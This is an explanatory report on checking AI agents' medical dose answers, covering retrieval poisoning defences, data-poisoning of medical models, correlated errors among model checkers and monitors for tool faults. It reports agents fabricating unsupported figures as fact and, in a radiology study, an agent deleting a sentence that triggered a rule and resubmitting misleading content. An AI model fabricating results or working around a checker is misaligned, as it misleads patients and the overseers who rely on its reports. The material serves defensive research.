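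In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured how much damage faults in one shared document collection can do. They turned exam questions from 57 subjects into 182,546 short reference documents, most of them deliberately damaged, and had five models answer 700 questions. One small model got 42.3% right without documents and 98.6% with sound ones. When the documents contained plausible false facts, it got 27%, which is worse than with no documents at all. A second search under the same conditions would have returned more damaged documents.

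Numerical typos did much less harm in this test, but this is little reassurance about dosing, because the researchers kept the correct answer in those documents and changed other figures. A typo in a dosing table can change the dose itself.

### A step-by-step check

A check that avoids these links could have seven steps. Each step follows from the evidence so far, but the full sequence is untested.

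1. Split the draft answer into fields: drug, product strength, route, patient group, weight, amount, unit, interval and daily maximum. The patient group should include the child's age and the reason for treatment, because a starting dose for surgery differs from a dose for fever.
2. Convert the values to kilograms, milligrams, millilitres and hours, and keep the original number and unit beside each result. A weight without a unit should stop the check.
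3. Record where each field came from, such as a dated web page, the health record, the parent, the bottle or nowhere.
4. Look up the dosing rule again by another route. Supply the drug, route, patient group and country, but not the draft answer or the agent's working text.
5. Recalculate the dose with ordinary code.
6. Test the result against the limits for a single dose and a day, and test whether the weight fits the child's age.
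7. Report agreement, a conflict in a named field, or no answer.

In outline, steps 4 to 7 look like this:

```
rule = look_up(drug, route, age, reason, country)   # draft answer hidden
if rule is missing:                     return NO ANSWER

if weight does not fit age
   or parent reports another weight:    return CONFLICT (weight)

low, high = rule.min * weight, rule.max * weight
draft_mg  = draft_mL * draft_strength
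if draft_mg < low or draft_mg > high:   return CONFLICT (amount)

if interval or daily maximum is missing
   or breaks the rule:                  return CONFLICT (frequency)

if nobody has read the bottle:          return NO ANSWER (volume)
if bottle_strength != draft_strength:   return CONFLICT (strength)
return AGREEMENT
```

The agent has to compare the amount with a range because sound references differ. The Tylenol label lists 160 mg for every child from 24 to 35 lb, which is 14.7 mg/kg for the lightest and 10.1 mg/kg for the heaviest. A range of 10 to 15 mg/kg therefore includes both the label's doses and the Sydney formula. For the 26 lb child, the range is 118 to 177 mg, plus perhaps 5% for rounding. A planted figure of 12 mg/kg would pass, but some children would also get that dose under the label.

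References also disagree about frequency, as the label and MedlinePlus do. The software should choose the reference, mainly by country, before it retrieves any values. Otherwise an agent could keep looking until it found a reference that matched its draft.

A failed lookup must count as no answer, never as agreement. The filter that Bin Munir and colleagues built keeps a document if the final test fails to run, which makes sense when the aim is to avoid losing good evidence. In a dose check, the same rule would approve a dose whenever the connection to the source failed.

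### Why a conflict should not be averaged or put to a vote

Suppose the record lists 26 kg and the parent says 26 lb. The two weights give doses of 390 mg and 177 mg. Their average is 284 mg, or 24 mg/kg for a 26 lb child, which neither the label nor the guideline recommends. Averaging also hides the check's one useful finding, that somebody needs to establish the child's weight.

A vote would be no better, because it counts copies as separate observations. A hospital letter and a pharmacy's file may both have taken the 26 kg from the same record, and the parent would then lose three to one. In fault B, many American pages correctly give the strength of the common liquid as 160 mg in 5 mL, but they are irrelevant to a family whose bottle contains 100 mg per mL.

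When there is a conflict, the agent should instead go back to a source that can settle the disputed field. Weighing the child settles the weight, and checking the bottle settles the strength. For the dosing rule, the agent should use the reference that applies in the parent's country, provided that it covers the product and the patient.

### Running the child's dose through the check

In fault A, the draft answer is 390 mg. The second lookup correctly returns 15 mg/kg, and the code multiplies this by the recorded weight of 26 kg and also gets 390 mg. The dose passes the single-dose limit check too, because the software divides it by the same weight. Checking more drug references would give the same result, because the code would still use the recorded weight.

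The child's age can resolve the deadlock. If the record contains a date of birth, software can make the comparison with the Tylenol label described earlier and find that 26 kg is above the range for a two-year-old. Many healthy children weigh slightly more or less than the label's range for their age, so software could ignore a difference of one row. It would still catch this error, because mistaking pounds for kilograms multiplies the weight by 2.2, which moves every child in the row for ages two to three up by more than one row.

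Asking the parent is more direct, and it works even if the record has no age. The question should be open, such as "How much does your child weigh, and is that in pounds or kilograms?", because showing the parent the recorded figure first would prime the answer. The parent may still misremember the weight or repeat one learned from a form with the same mistake, so weighing the child again is the best check.

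In fault B, the weight is right, 5.5 mL of the common liquid contains the right dose, and an American reference confirms that liquid's strength. Every test passes until the software checks whether anyone has read the bottle. Without that reading, it can support a dose of about 177 mg but not a volume. If the parent reads out "100 mg per 1 mL", the strength differs from the common liquid's and the volume becomes 1.8 mL. An Australian product list might raise suspicion earlier by showing that drops of this strength are on sale, but it couldn't show which bottle this family owns.

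The table applies the same check to all the faults from the first section.

| Fault | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Stale page, 1.8 mL for the old drops | Reading the bottle |
| Misread decimal, 55 mL | The recalculated range |
| Mixed units (fault A) | The age test or the parent's answer |
| Wrong line, 20 mg/kg for surgery | The second lookup, if it includes the reason for treatment |
| Wrong patient's record | The parent's answer, because the sibling's age and weight fit each other |
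| Partial return | The empty field for the daily maximum |
| Planted text, 25 mg/kg | The second lookup |
| Invented volume, 10 mL | The missing origin and the recalculated range |
| Different bottle (fault B) | Reading the bottle |

### Official sources an agent can query

DailyMed is a natural starting point for an American agent because it publishes drug labels in a format that software can read. But the consumer guide Worst Pills, Best Pills warns that a search often finds several listings for one drug and that some are out of date. An agent should therefore match the exact product and check the label's date instead of taking the first result.

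The label on DailyMed may also differ from the FDA-approved label on Drugs@FDA. According to FDA training slides, a DailyMed label can include new safety information that the agency is still reviewing. A difference between the two sites could therefore be an error or an early warning, which is another reason not to let software choose between them automatically.

An agent could find a current label on Drugs@FDA by following the steps that Pediatric Trials Network (2026) gives researchers. It would select the product in the right formulation and open the label with the most recent action date. If the original brand has been discontinued, it would use a generic version.

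Paracetamol may have no approved label. According to the FDA's label repository, the agency does not individually review and approve most over-the-counter drugs. Companies may sell them if they follow general rules for that type of medicine. The FDA also has not verified the labels displayed there, according to the repository, and they may not match the products now on sale. An agent that checks a dose there can confirm what a company submitted, but not what is printed on the user's bottle.

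openFDA lets software request labels and approval records directly. openFDA's *Drugs@FDA Overview* lists updates every weekday and warns that different datasets use different identifiers, which can make it hard to find the same drug in each. openFDA also tells users not to rely on it for decisions about medical care. That warning doesn't rule it out as one input to a check, but an agent should not treat a match there as clinical approval.

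An agent can use RxNorm, a drug naming system from the National Library of Medicine, to confirm that two records concern the same product. RxNorm gives standard codes to drugs, including particular combinations of ingredient, strength and form. It does not recommend doses, so it can't replace a label or a formulary.

National formularies, such as the *British National Formulary for Children*, contain dosing advice that editors have prepared for clinicians. They are useful to compare with company labels, although an editor may have taken a figure from a label. Advice also varies with local products and practice, so an agent has to know which country the parent is in and search for acetaminophen in an American source or paracetamol in a British or Australian one. If it can't establish the country, it should not simply use the first source that responds.

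### Answering from each document separately

Most research on protecting agents from false documents concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and a model answers from them. An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the documents at once, so a single false passage can determine the answer.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group alone, so a false passage can spoil only one group's answer. It then combines the answers. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword, and the model writes its final reply from the common keywords without seeing the passages again.

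RobustRAG reduced the success rate of attacks from more than 90% to about 10%. On one set of news questions, the researchers also proved that 38% of the answers would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote, as long as the number of false passages was limited. Both results depend on useful, sound passages outnumbering false ones. Otherwise, as Xiang and colleagues point out, even a person could not answer correctly from the passages alone.

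A successor, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), involved three of the same researchers and also had a model answer from each page separately. A second model then checked every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software kept the largest set of pages whose answers did not contradict each other. If two sets were the same size, it kept the one with higher-ranked pages.

In a test with GPT-4o-mini and ten pages per question, planted instructions on the top page cut an undefended system's accuracy on news questions from 77% to 49%. With the new defence, accuracy fell from 76% to 70%. With RobustRAG, it fell from 71% to 68%.

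The newer method's mathematical guarantee holds if an attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and the contradiction detector rarely fails. The detector scored about 91% on ordinary test sentences and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. Doses might well be difficult for it, because "5 mL" and "160 mg" can describe the same dose, while "15 mg/kg" and "25 mg/kg" differ by only one character. Converting the answers into fields first would turn the comparison into simple arithmetic.

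Xiang and colleagues did not rely on search rankings or dates, because an attacker can manipulate both. Shen and colleagues, however, consider a high rank hard to fake, since search engines have spent two decades fighting manipulation. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) takes a related approach and multiplies each document's search score by a rating of its source. Neither rankings nor reputation would protect much against accidental errors, because a reputable children's clinic can still have an old dosing chart on its website.

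### How large does the sound majority have to be?

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the majority requirement explicit. The software retrieves a set of texts, forms every possible group of n texts from it, and represents each group as a point, placing groups with similar meanings close together. It then finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points and uses the group at its centre. When a fifth of the retrieved texts were false, the system answered 71% of questions correctly on one dataset and gave the attacker's answer to 1%.

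If ε (epsilon) is the number of false texts, the method needs more than half of all groups to be free of them:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

Here C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts from K. Ten texts form 45 pairs. If two texts are false, 28 pairs contain no false text, which is enough for the guarantee to hold. If three are false, only 21 such pairs remain, so the guarantee fails even though seven of the ten texts are sound.

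Tan and colleagues argue that planting so many false texts would be too expensive for an attacker. That is reasonable for a large public collection, but errors can also spread by accident, as when many websites copy the same outdated dosing table. When Yang, Ma and Du let models search their whole collection, in which damaged versions outnumbered clean ones twelve to one, about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged. Planted text can also make several sources appear to corroborate each other.

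### Filtering out planted documents

Other defences try to remove planted documents before they reach the model. The filter from Bin Munir and colleagues has three layers. One groups the documents by meaning and keeps the largest group, which is another majority rule. Another removes passages that begin by repeating the user's question, a common trick for ranking highly. The last has a language model compare each passage with what it learned in training.

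The first two layers cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on one set of questions and from 87% to 14% on a harder set. Attackers who knew about the filter and paraphrased the question succeeded 32% of the time. Adding the third layer lowered that to 15% but took an extra 16 to 19 seconds per question.

*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removes passages unusually dense in words from the question and the likely answer. Planted passages are often dense in these words because they have to rank highly and also push a particular answer. A good dosing table may be just as dense, since it contains little besides a drug name, weights and amounts, so a filter of this kind could discard the best source. It could also keep a genuine article in which someone had changed only the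 dose.

### Deciding when to trust retrieved evidence

A model can make mistakes by trusting false evidence or by ignoring sound evidence. Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, tested software that decides for each question whether to rely on the retrieved evidence. It compares five candidate answers, including one from the model's own knowledge, one from the retrieved evidence and one from a separate model that sees only the question and the first answer. A small trained program, called a router, estimates which is most likely to be right. It keeps the model's direct answer unless another is clearly better or a separate judge has marked the evidence as trustworthy.

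The researchers used seven sets of multiple-choice medical questions, four of which came with false evidence or false reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the methods.

| Method | False evidence | Useful evidence | Average of seven sets | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 86.4 | 48.1 | 75.0 | 48.1 |
| Answer from the evidence | 54.7 | 69.7 | 56.4 | 21.7 |
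| RobustRAG | 80.9 | 49.8 | 65.5 | 40.2 |
| InstructRAG, which explains its use of each document | 91.1 | 72.2 | 78.0 | 54.6 |
| Router | 88.1 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 69.2 |

The router's average was barely higher than InstructRAG's, and chance could explain the difference. Its advantage was that it did not do very badly on any set. Voting on the same five candidates did worse than the router, averaging at most 77.2% and falling to 59.8% on its worst set. RobustRAG's poor result may be partly due to the test, which supplied only one piece of evidence per question, so there was probably no sound majority for it to use.

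The method depends on the judge, which identified 92% to 93% of the false evidence in checks before the final test. The judge could miss an unfamiliar kind of falsehood. Even with the judge working well, the router replaced 4.0% to 12.9% of correct direct answers with wrong ones in the four corrupted sets.

An agent can't use the model's own knowledge to check facts about one child, such as a weight, and relying on that knowledge is risky when a guideline has changed since the model was trained.

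### When the model's own knowledge is corrupt

A model's own knowledge can also contain planted errors. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on models' training data. Replacing 0.001% of the data with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to spread medical errors, yet they scored as well as uncorrupted models on standard medical tests.

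To catch the errors, the researchers compared the models' statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct (the precision), was 85.7%. The precision follows from those two numbers:

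precision = (0.857 × 0.919) ÷ (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) = 0.80

About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. The comparison is useful because the graph is separate from the model, so poisoned training text can't change it. But it depends on the graph being correct and complete. A link between paracetamol and fever also wouldn't reveal a wrong amount. To check doses, a graph would have to store the amount, patient group, route and interval, and would then resemble a formulary.

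### Checking an agent's work against guidelines

In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) checked the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. Their agents worked through hospital records, requested examinations and diagnosed one of three abdominal diseases. For each diagnosis, the software retrieved a clinical guideline, and a language model estimated the probability that each step was consistent with it.

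With a single guideline, the software combines these estimates into a score, S:

S = Σ βᵀ⁻ⁱ × ln(sᵢ ÷ (1 − sᵢ))

Here sᵢ is the estimate for step i, and T is the number of steps. An estimate of 0.9 adds about 2.2 to the score, 0.5 adds nothing and 0.1 subtracts 2.2. Early steps rest on little information, so the researchers set β (beta) to 0.5, which halves a step's weight for each step that follows it. They then used 100 cases with known outcomes to convert the scores into probabilities that the diagnosis was correct.

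The method distinguished correct cases from wrong ones much better with the full guideline. Its score is how often it ranked a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. In tests with the smaller of two models, the method scored 63% with an empty guideline, 76% with a short summary and 86% with the full text. Using three guidelines, and comparing doubtful cases with guidelines for rival diagnoses, raised the score to 95%.

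The scores could also help an agent choose between several attempts. With the larger model, picking the attempt that best fitted the guidelines raised diagnostic accuracy from 58.9% to 78.3%, compared with 70.0% for choosing the most common answer. Repeated attempts by one model can share the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence, much like agreement between pages derived from the same source.

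Three clinicians reviewed 50 of the cases and rated the tool's overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5, which is an encouraging result from a small trial. The method also depends on the guideline being sound and suited to the patient, and Zhang, Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines can be flawed or outdated. They tested the method on diagnoses of three diseases, but not on doses. A dosing version might detect that an agent had never confirmed the child's weight or asked about the bottle, since a good guideline can list both as required steps, but the parent would still need to supply the answers.

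## Does a second model or a set of fixed rules catch what the first model missed?

Second models and fixed rules catch some errors, but both tend to miss plausible false statements in the sources. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that the two together prevented about a third of serious errors by AI agents in simulated hospital records. One in six cases with misleading information still ended in a serious error. Other experiments suggest that errors get through because different models often make the same mistakes and because rules work only when they have reliable information to compare an answer with.

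### Five ways to add a checker

| Design | What the checker usually sees | Does the first answer prime it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews itself | The question, the tool returns and its own working | Yes |
| The same model runs again | The question, with the same tool returns or new ones | No, if the developer hides the first answer |
| A different model reviews | The answer, with or without its sources | Usually |
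| Fixed rules test the output | Selected fields, such as drug, amount and time | No, but they can inherit a wrong input |
| Rules and a model together | Fields for the rules, the answer and its sources for the model | The model, usually |

Priming affects models as well as nurses. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a model evaluates less independently when it is shown earlier scores. A developer can avoid this by having the second model answer the question without seeing the first answer, then using software to compare the two. This does not correct any errors in the sources.

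### Why repeated runs agree on a wrong value

Suppose an agent answers the parent's question five times, and each run reads the record that gives the 26 lb child's weight as 26 kg. Every run multiplies 15 mg/kg by 26 kg and gets 390 mg. The agreement shows that the model calculates consistently, but it is no evidence that the weight is right, because all five runs took it from the same record. Likewise, if five runs read the same page with a planted dose, their agreement is no evidence that the dose is right.

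Eminovic and colleagues ran two of their agents three times on each case, and the outcomes matched in 87.5% to 89.3% of episodes. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.59 to 0.66. When two runs have the same error rate, kappa equals ρ in the joint-miss formula. If each run is wrong in 20% of cases, a ρ of about 0.6 means the second run will also be wrong in roughly 70% of the cases the first got wrong.

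### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random picks among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

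Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when different companies made them. This suggests that progress in AI won't by itself make checkers more independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much evidence a panel of models provides. The nine models came from seven families and judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The effective number of independent votes, for k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, is

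n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Adding more equally correlated models could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

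Kohli's test counted whatever most of 100 people had chosen as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth about two independent votes when the task was to choose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure, 3.5 votes from ten openly downloadable models.

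The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction.

These results matter for a system in which two models answer separately and software stops any answer on which they differ. A wrong answer gets through only if both models give the same one:

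P(undetected) = P(both wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were unrelated and each picked among three wrong answers at random, they would agree on a wrong answer, and so miss the error, in 0.3% of cases. With an error correlation of 0.39 and a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer when both are wrong, that share rises to 2.7%, about eight times as high. The correlation and the 60% figure come from different tests, so this is only an illustration. For doses, two models would seldom produce the same wrong number by chance, but they can easily copy the same wrong number from a page.

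### Can a model judge an answer it is shown?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models from several families check their own answers and one another's in nine tests. They measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. If a model is right 80% of the time and 90% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is ten percentage points.

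Checking by a model from another family helped the most, and self-review helped the least. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was reviewing, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-review, perhaps because they already check their work while solving the problem. Models in the Qwen3 family used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their original solutions.

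Checking also worked better for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual recall, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered. By analogy, a second model should be fairly good at noticing that 15 × 11.8 is not 390, but worse at noticing that 15 mg/kg is the wrong dose, unless it looks the dose up.

The evidence that models prefer their own writing is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own text. Even without such a preference, a model can favour others that make the same mistakes it does. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself.

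### Required and optional checks

Self-review did much better in *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026). Two Claude models worked on 31 mathematical problems using tools, and the researchers replaced one tool result per problem with a plausible wrong one. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct after this replacement. The last column shows how often a model flagged a correct result as wrong when nothing had been replaced.

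| Policy | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | Sound returns distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4 | 81.5 | – |
| Required review by the same model | 100 | 100 | 3.2 |
| Optional review by a fresh run that sees only the problem and the result | 79.3 | 80.0 | 0 |
| Optional check by a different mathematical method | 79.3 | 84.6 | 0 |

Each accuracy figure is based on 25 to 29 problems, and the 3.2% false-alarm rate is one false alarm in 31 for each model. The optional checks helped little because the models usually skipped them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 corrupted trials and the other method in 19 of 55. The final answer was right in 25 of the 26 trials where they used a check. The models may have asked for a check mainly when an error was easy to see, so the optional checkers might not do as well if every answer went through them.

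Self-review succeeded here but failed for Lu and colleagues, probably because the errors came from different sources. Lu and colleagues asked models to find their own mistakes, while here the mistake came from a tool and the models could often work out the right answer unaided. In one case, a tool returned 88/5 for 2x² − 2 at x = 3. Sonnet calculated the value itself, got 16 and called the tool again.

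In 11 of the 55 trials with required review, the model repeated the identical call and received the true value. This worked because the tool returned only one false value per problem. Neither recalculating nor repeating the call would correct a wrong weight in a health record. In the arithmetic tests by Yang and colleagues, where the tool stayed faulty, telling the model to compare the tool's output with what it already knew helped much less.

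### Checking whether the answer matches the tools

A rule-based checker can test whether a value in an agent's answer came from a tool. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built such a test into a monitor for agents that worked with files, databases and web services. They gave four agents 30 tasks and introduced nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. In 6% to 26% of these runs, depending on the agent, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which the researchers call fabrication.

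The fabrication rate depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. When the system refused an agent permission to open a file, the agent usually reported that it couldn't get the data, and only 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication. The rate was 38.3% when a tool returned part of the data with no error message. In one such run, the agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000. The true total was $48,750.

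The monitor used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise the agent's steps after an error appeared. Code then checked the final answer. It rejected the answer if none of the main values appeared in any tool's output, and it recalculated totals from the retrieved rows. Only the last check, whether the answer addressed the question, used a model. After a rejection, the agent could revise its answer once.

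| Outcome, % of faulted runs | No monitor | Code tests, without the model's last test | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Fabricated | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Reported failure or gave no result | 37.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 |
| Fabricated, when data were cut short | 38.3 | 40.7 | 32.1 |

An earlier version asked a model directly whether the answer was fabricated. The model rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so its rejections were barely informative. Code did better because it compared specific values.

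The last row of the table shows the limit of this approach. When an agent receives only half the rows of data, a total calculated from them still matches what it received. In 224 of 324 such runs, the full monitor never intervened because no error had appeared to trigger it. Telling agents never to invent values didn't help with these faults either.

The same test could flag an invented volume of 10 mL for the feverish child, because no source contains it. It would accept a planted 25 mg/kg, which appears in a source, and 390 mg, which follows correctly from the recorded weight.

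### What the checker has to compare with

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows how much a checker depends on its reference. In simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tasks, Gurram changed one detail of an agent's first tool call, such as the city or the patient's identifier, and compared the result with an unaltered run of the same task. A deterministic validator, which is software that always gives the same verdict on the same input, worked out from the user's question what the tools should have returned. It then checked the agent's calls and the values in the agent's answer.

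Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the validator found that the change raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three language models judging the same runs found a rise of only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. When the altered call ran without technical errors, the validator found a rise of 44.7 points and the panel found a rise of 9.6.

The comparison between code and models was unfair because the model judges had only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they couldn't tell whether a temperature belonged to Mumbai or to another city. People given the same descriptions did no better. When the validator disagreed with the majority of three human annotators, the simulated data supported the validator in 16 of 18 cases and the annotators in none. Most of the models were old, but a newer judge given only the description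 would face the same problem.

Because the tools were simulated, the validator could also compute the right answer, which no checker can do in ordinary use. Gurram tested a simpler set of rules without access to the right answers. These rules withheld an answer after repeated tool errors, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, they withheld answers on 186 tasks that the validator could score. In a comparison run without the rules, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the roughly 130 expected among 186 tasks picked at random. One reason the rules did worse than random selection was that list numbering and parts of dates triggered the number rule.

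Rules can reliably detect whether an agent used a tool at all. Depending on the model, agents reported results without calling a tool in up to 42.5% of runs. This happened partly because Gurram's software accepted an answer written at the same time as the request. Requiring a logged tool result before accepting an answer would prevent this.

### Six agents in a simulated radiology department

The radiology study most closely matches the case of an agent reading a false statement in a medical record. Eminovic and colleagues wrote 48 synthetic cases in which an agent had to record who had been told about a finding, prepare notes for a cancer meeting or update a patient's follow-up. They made a second version of 43 of these cases with a misleading statement in an outside document, such as a transfer letter that gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

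Six agents worked through every version under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 episodes. The first level checked only basics such as permissions and patient identity. The second added 11 rules, which checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current. The third added a model, Gemma 4 31B, that reviewed each entry that passed the rules before the agent could save it. This model could read everything the agent could, including the misleading document.

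The share of episodes with a high-severity error, one that could immediately affect a patient's care, fell from 19.4% to 16.7% with the rules and to 13.2% with the rules and the second model. The fall of 2.8 percentage points with the rules alone could be due to chance (the confidence interval ran from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5), but the further fall of 3.5 points with the second model was statistically significant. These averages across the six agents were exploratory, and the study was too small to show an effect for any single agent.

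In the versions with misleading information, 17.4% of episodes still ended in a high-severity error with both safeguards in place. Agents opened the misleading document about equally often whether or not they went on to make such an error, and 58% of the wrong statements they wrote cited it. The agents had usually seen the false statement and accepted it, so a rule that checks whether a source exists and is current will not catch the mistake.

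A larger checker did not help. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Gemma for two of the agents, errors rose by 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 8.4. The interval includes a modest benefit, so the result doesn't show that a checker's ability never matters. But both checkers read the same documents, and a more capable model cannot determine which lung collapsed if the only evidence it relies on is wrong.

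About two thirds of the blocked entries would have been correct. These false alarms did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed, because agents could revise and resubmit, but whether so many are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one. A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, sometimes because the agent deleted the sentence that had triggered the rule and resubmitted the misleading content.

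### Rules and models in pharmacies

Pharmacies have combined the two methods for several years. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, an Amazon Pharmacy system that turned prescribers' notes into clear directions. A small language model picked out the dose, route, frequency and other parts, and fixed rules assembled them into a sentence. The rules stopped the process if, for example, the frequency was missing, a part had two conflicting values, or the result contradicted a medication database.

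Near misses are errors that pharmacists catch before the medicine reaches the patient. In live use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the pharmacy's previous system. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed.

A retrospective test on 1,200 prescriptions suggests that MEDIC's design worked because its rules kept it from answering difficult cases, which then went to a person. Another language model, trained on 1.5 million directions, produced 1.5 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC across all the prescriptions. But on the roughly 80% that MEDIC's rules let it answer, the other model produced only 0.58 times as many as MEDIC.

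MEDIC could also compare a technician's typed directions with the prescriber's. In an offline test, it flagged 95.1% of past errors, although its live performance differed. This comparison could catch "once weekly" typed as "once daily", a potentially fatal mistake with methotrexate, but not a case where the prescriber had written "daily" by mistake.

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean system that compares prescriptions with facts about the patient. It combines 44 rules about factors such as weight and kidney function, more than a thousand rules about drug interactions, and a statistical model (not a language model) trained on past pharmacist interventions. In short trials on anticoagulants at three hospitals, pharmacists judged that 120 of 1,880 prescriptions needed intervention. The system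 flagged all 120, along with about 400 that did not. In earlier pilot tests, some alerts were wrong because the software retrieved outdated laboratory results, so a rule-based checker can make errors because of the same stale data as an agent.

 

Rules also catch only the errors they were written to cover. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital where the software detected errors in doses for paired organs, such as both eyes, only after pharmacists had refined its rules. Detecting an error did not always stop the prescription. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while reminders stopped 1.0%.

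The rule-based checker in *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) is closer to the parent's question. It extracts the medicine, dose and timing from a question about an over-the-counter drug, then checks them against the minimum interval and 24-hour limit on DailyMed labels. If the strength is missing, it returns "ambiguous" instead of guessing, which is the right response when nobody has checked the label on the bottle. It returns separate results for questions it can't parse and medicines it has no rule for. A language model could help interpret unclear wording, but the rules would then depend on inputs from the model.

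### Which errors each design leaves behind

None of the experiments tested all five designs on drug doses, so the table is an inference from their results.

| Design | Likely to catch | Likely to leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Tool errors that the model can recalculate | Its own misconceptions, and facts it can't work out |
| Same model again | Random slips, such as a misplaced decimal point | Habitual mistakes, and errors in shared sources |
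| Different model | More of the first model's faulty reasoning | Mistakes common to both models, and plausible false sources |
| Fixed rules | Missing fields, unsupported values and broken limits | False values that satisfy every rule, and cases without a rule |
| Rules and a model | Some overstated or contradictory claims as well | False statements that look well supported |

All five can miss the child's wrong weight if the checkers read only the recorded 26 kg and not the child's age or the weight the parent gave.

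## When is a check worth what it costs?

A check is worth doing when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the time and money it takes and the burden of its false alarms. When a second nurse does the check, the main cost is labour. In two children's hospitals, each double check took between six and ten minutes. An automated check of an AI agent's answer can take seconds, so its false alarms will probably be a greater burden than the checking itself. Clinicians already override most medication alerts from hospital software, including alerts about life-threatening reactions.

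### What a second nurse costs

On the Sydney children's wards, observers timed 803 double checks in 2016. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each, or 7.9 minutes for intravenous medicines and 5.5 for the rest. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day and required a double check for 69.3% of them:

1,800 × 0.693 × 6.4 minutes = 133 hours of nursing time a day

At A$55.21 an hour, that comes to A$2.7 million a year, or about A$5.90 a check. The total leaves out the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague.

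Westbrook gives higher figures in her May 2026 article, about 300 hours a day and A$4.5 million a year for one children's hospital. She cites the same study but assumes more than 3,000 doses a day and six to nine minutes per check. Her hourly cost must be lower than the study's, because her totals work out to about A$41 an hour. She may have counted only salaries, while the study included employers' other costs. The study's own totals are safer to quote because readers can reproduce them. Westbrook also estimates A$5 million a day for all Australian hospitals, which is about 400 times her figure for the one hospital, but she doesn't show the calculation.

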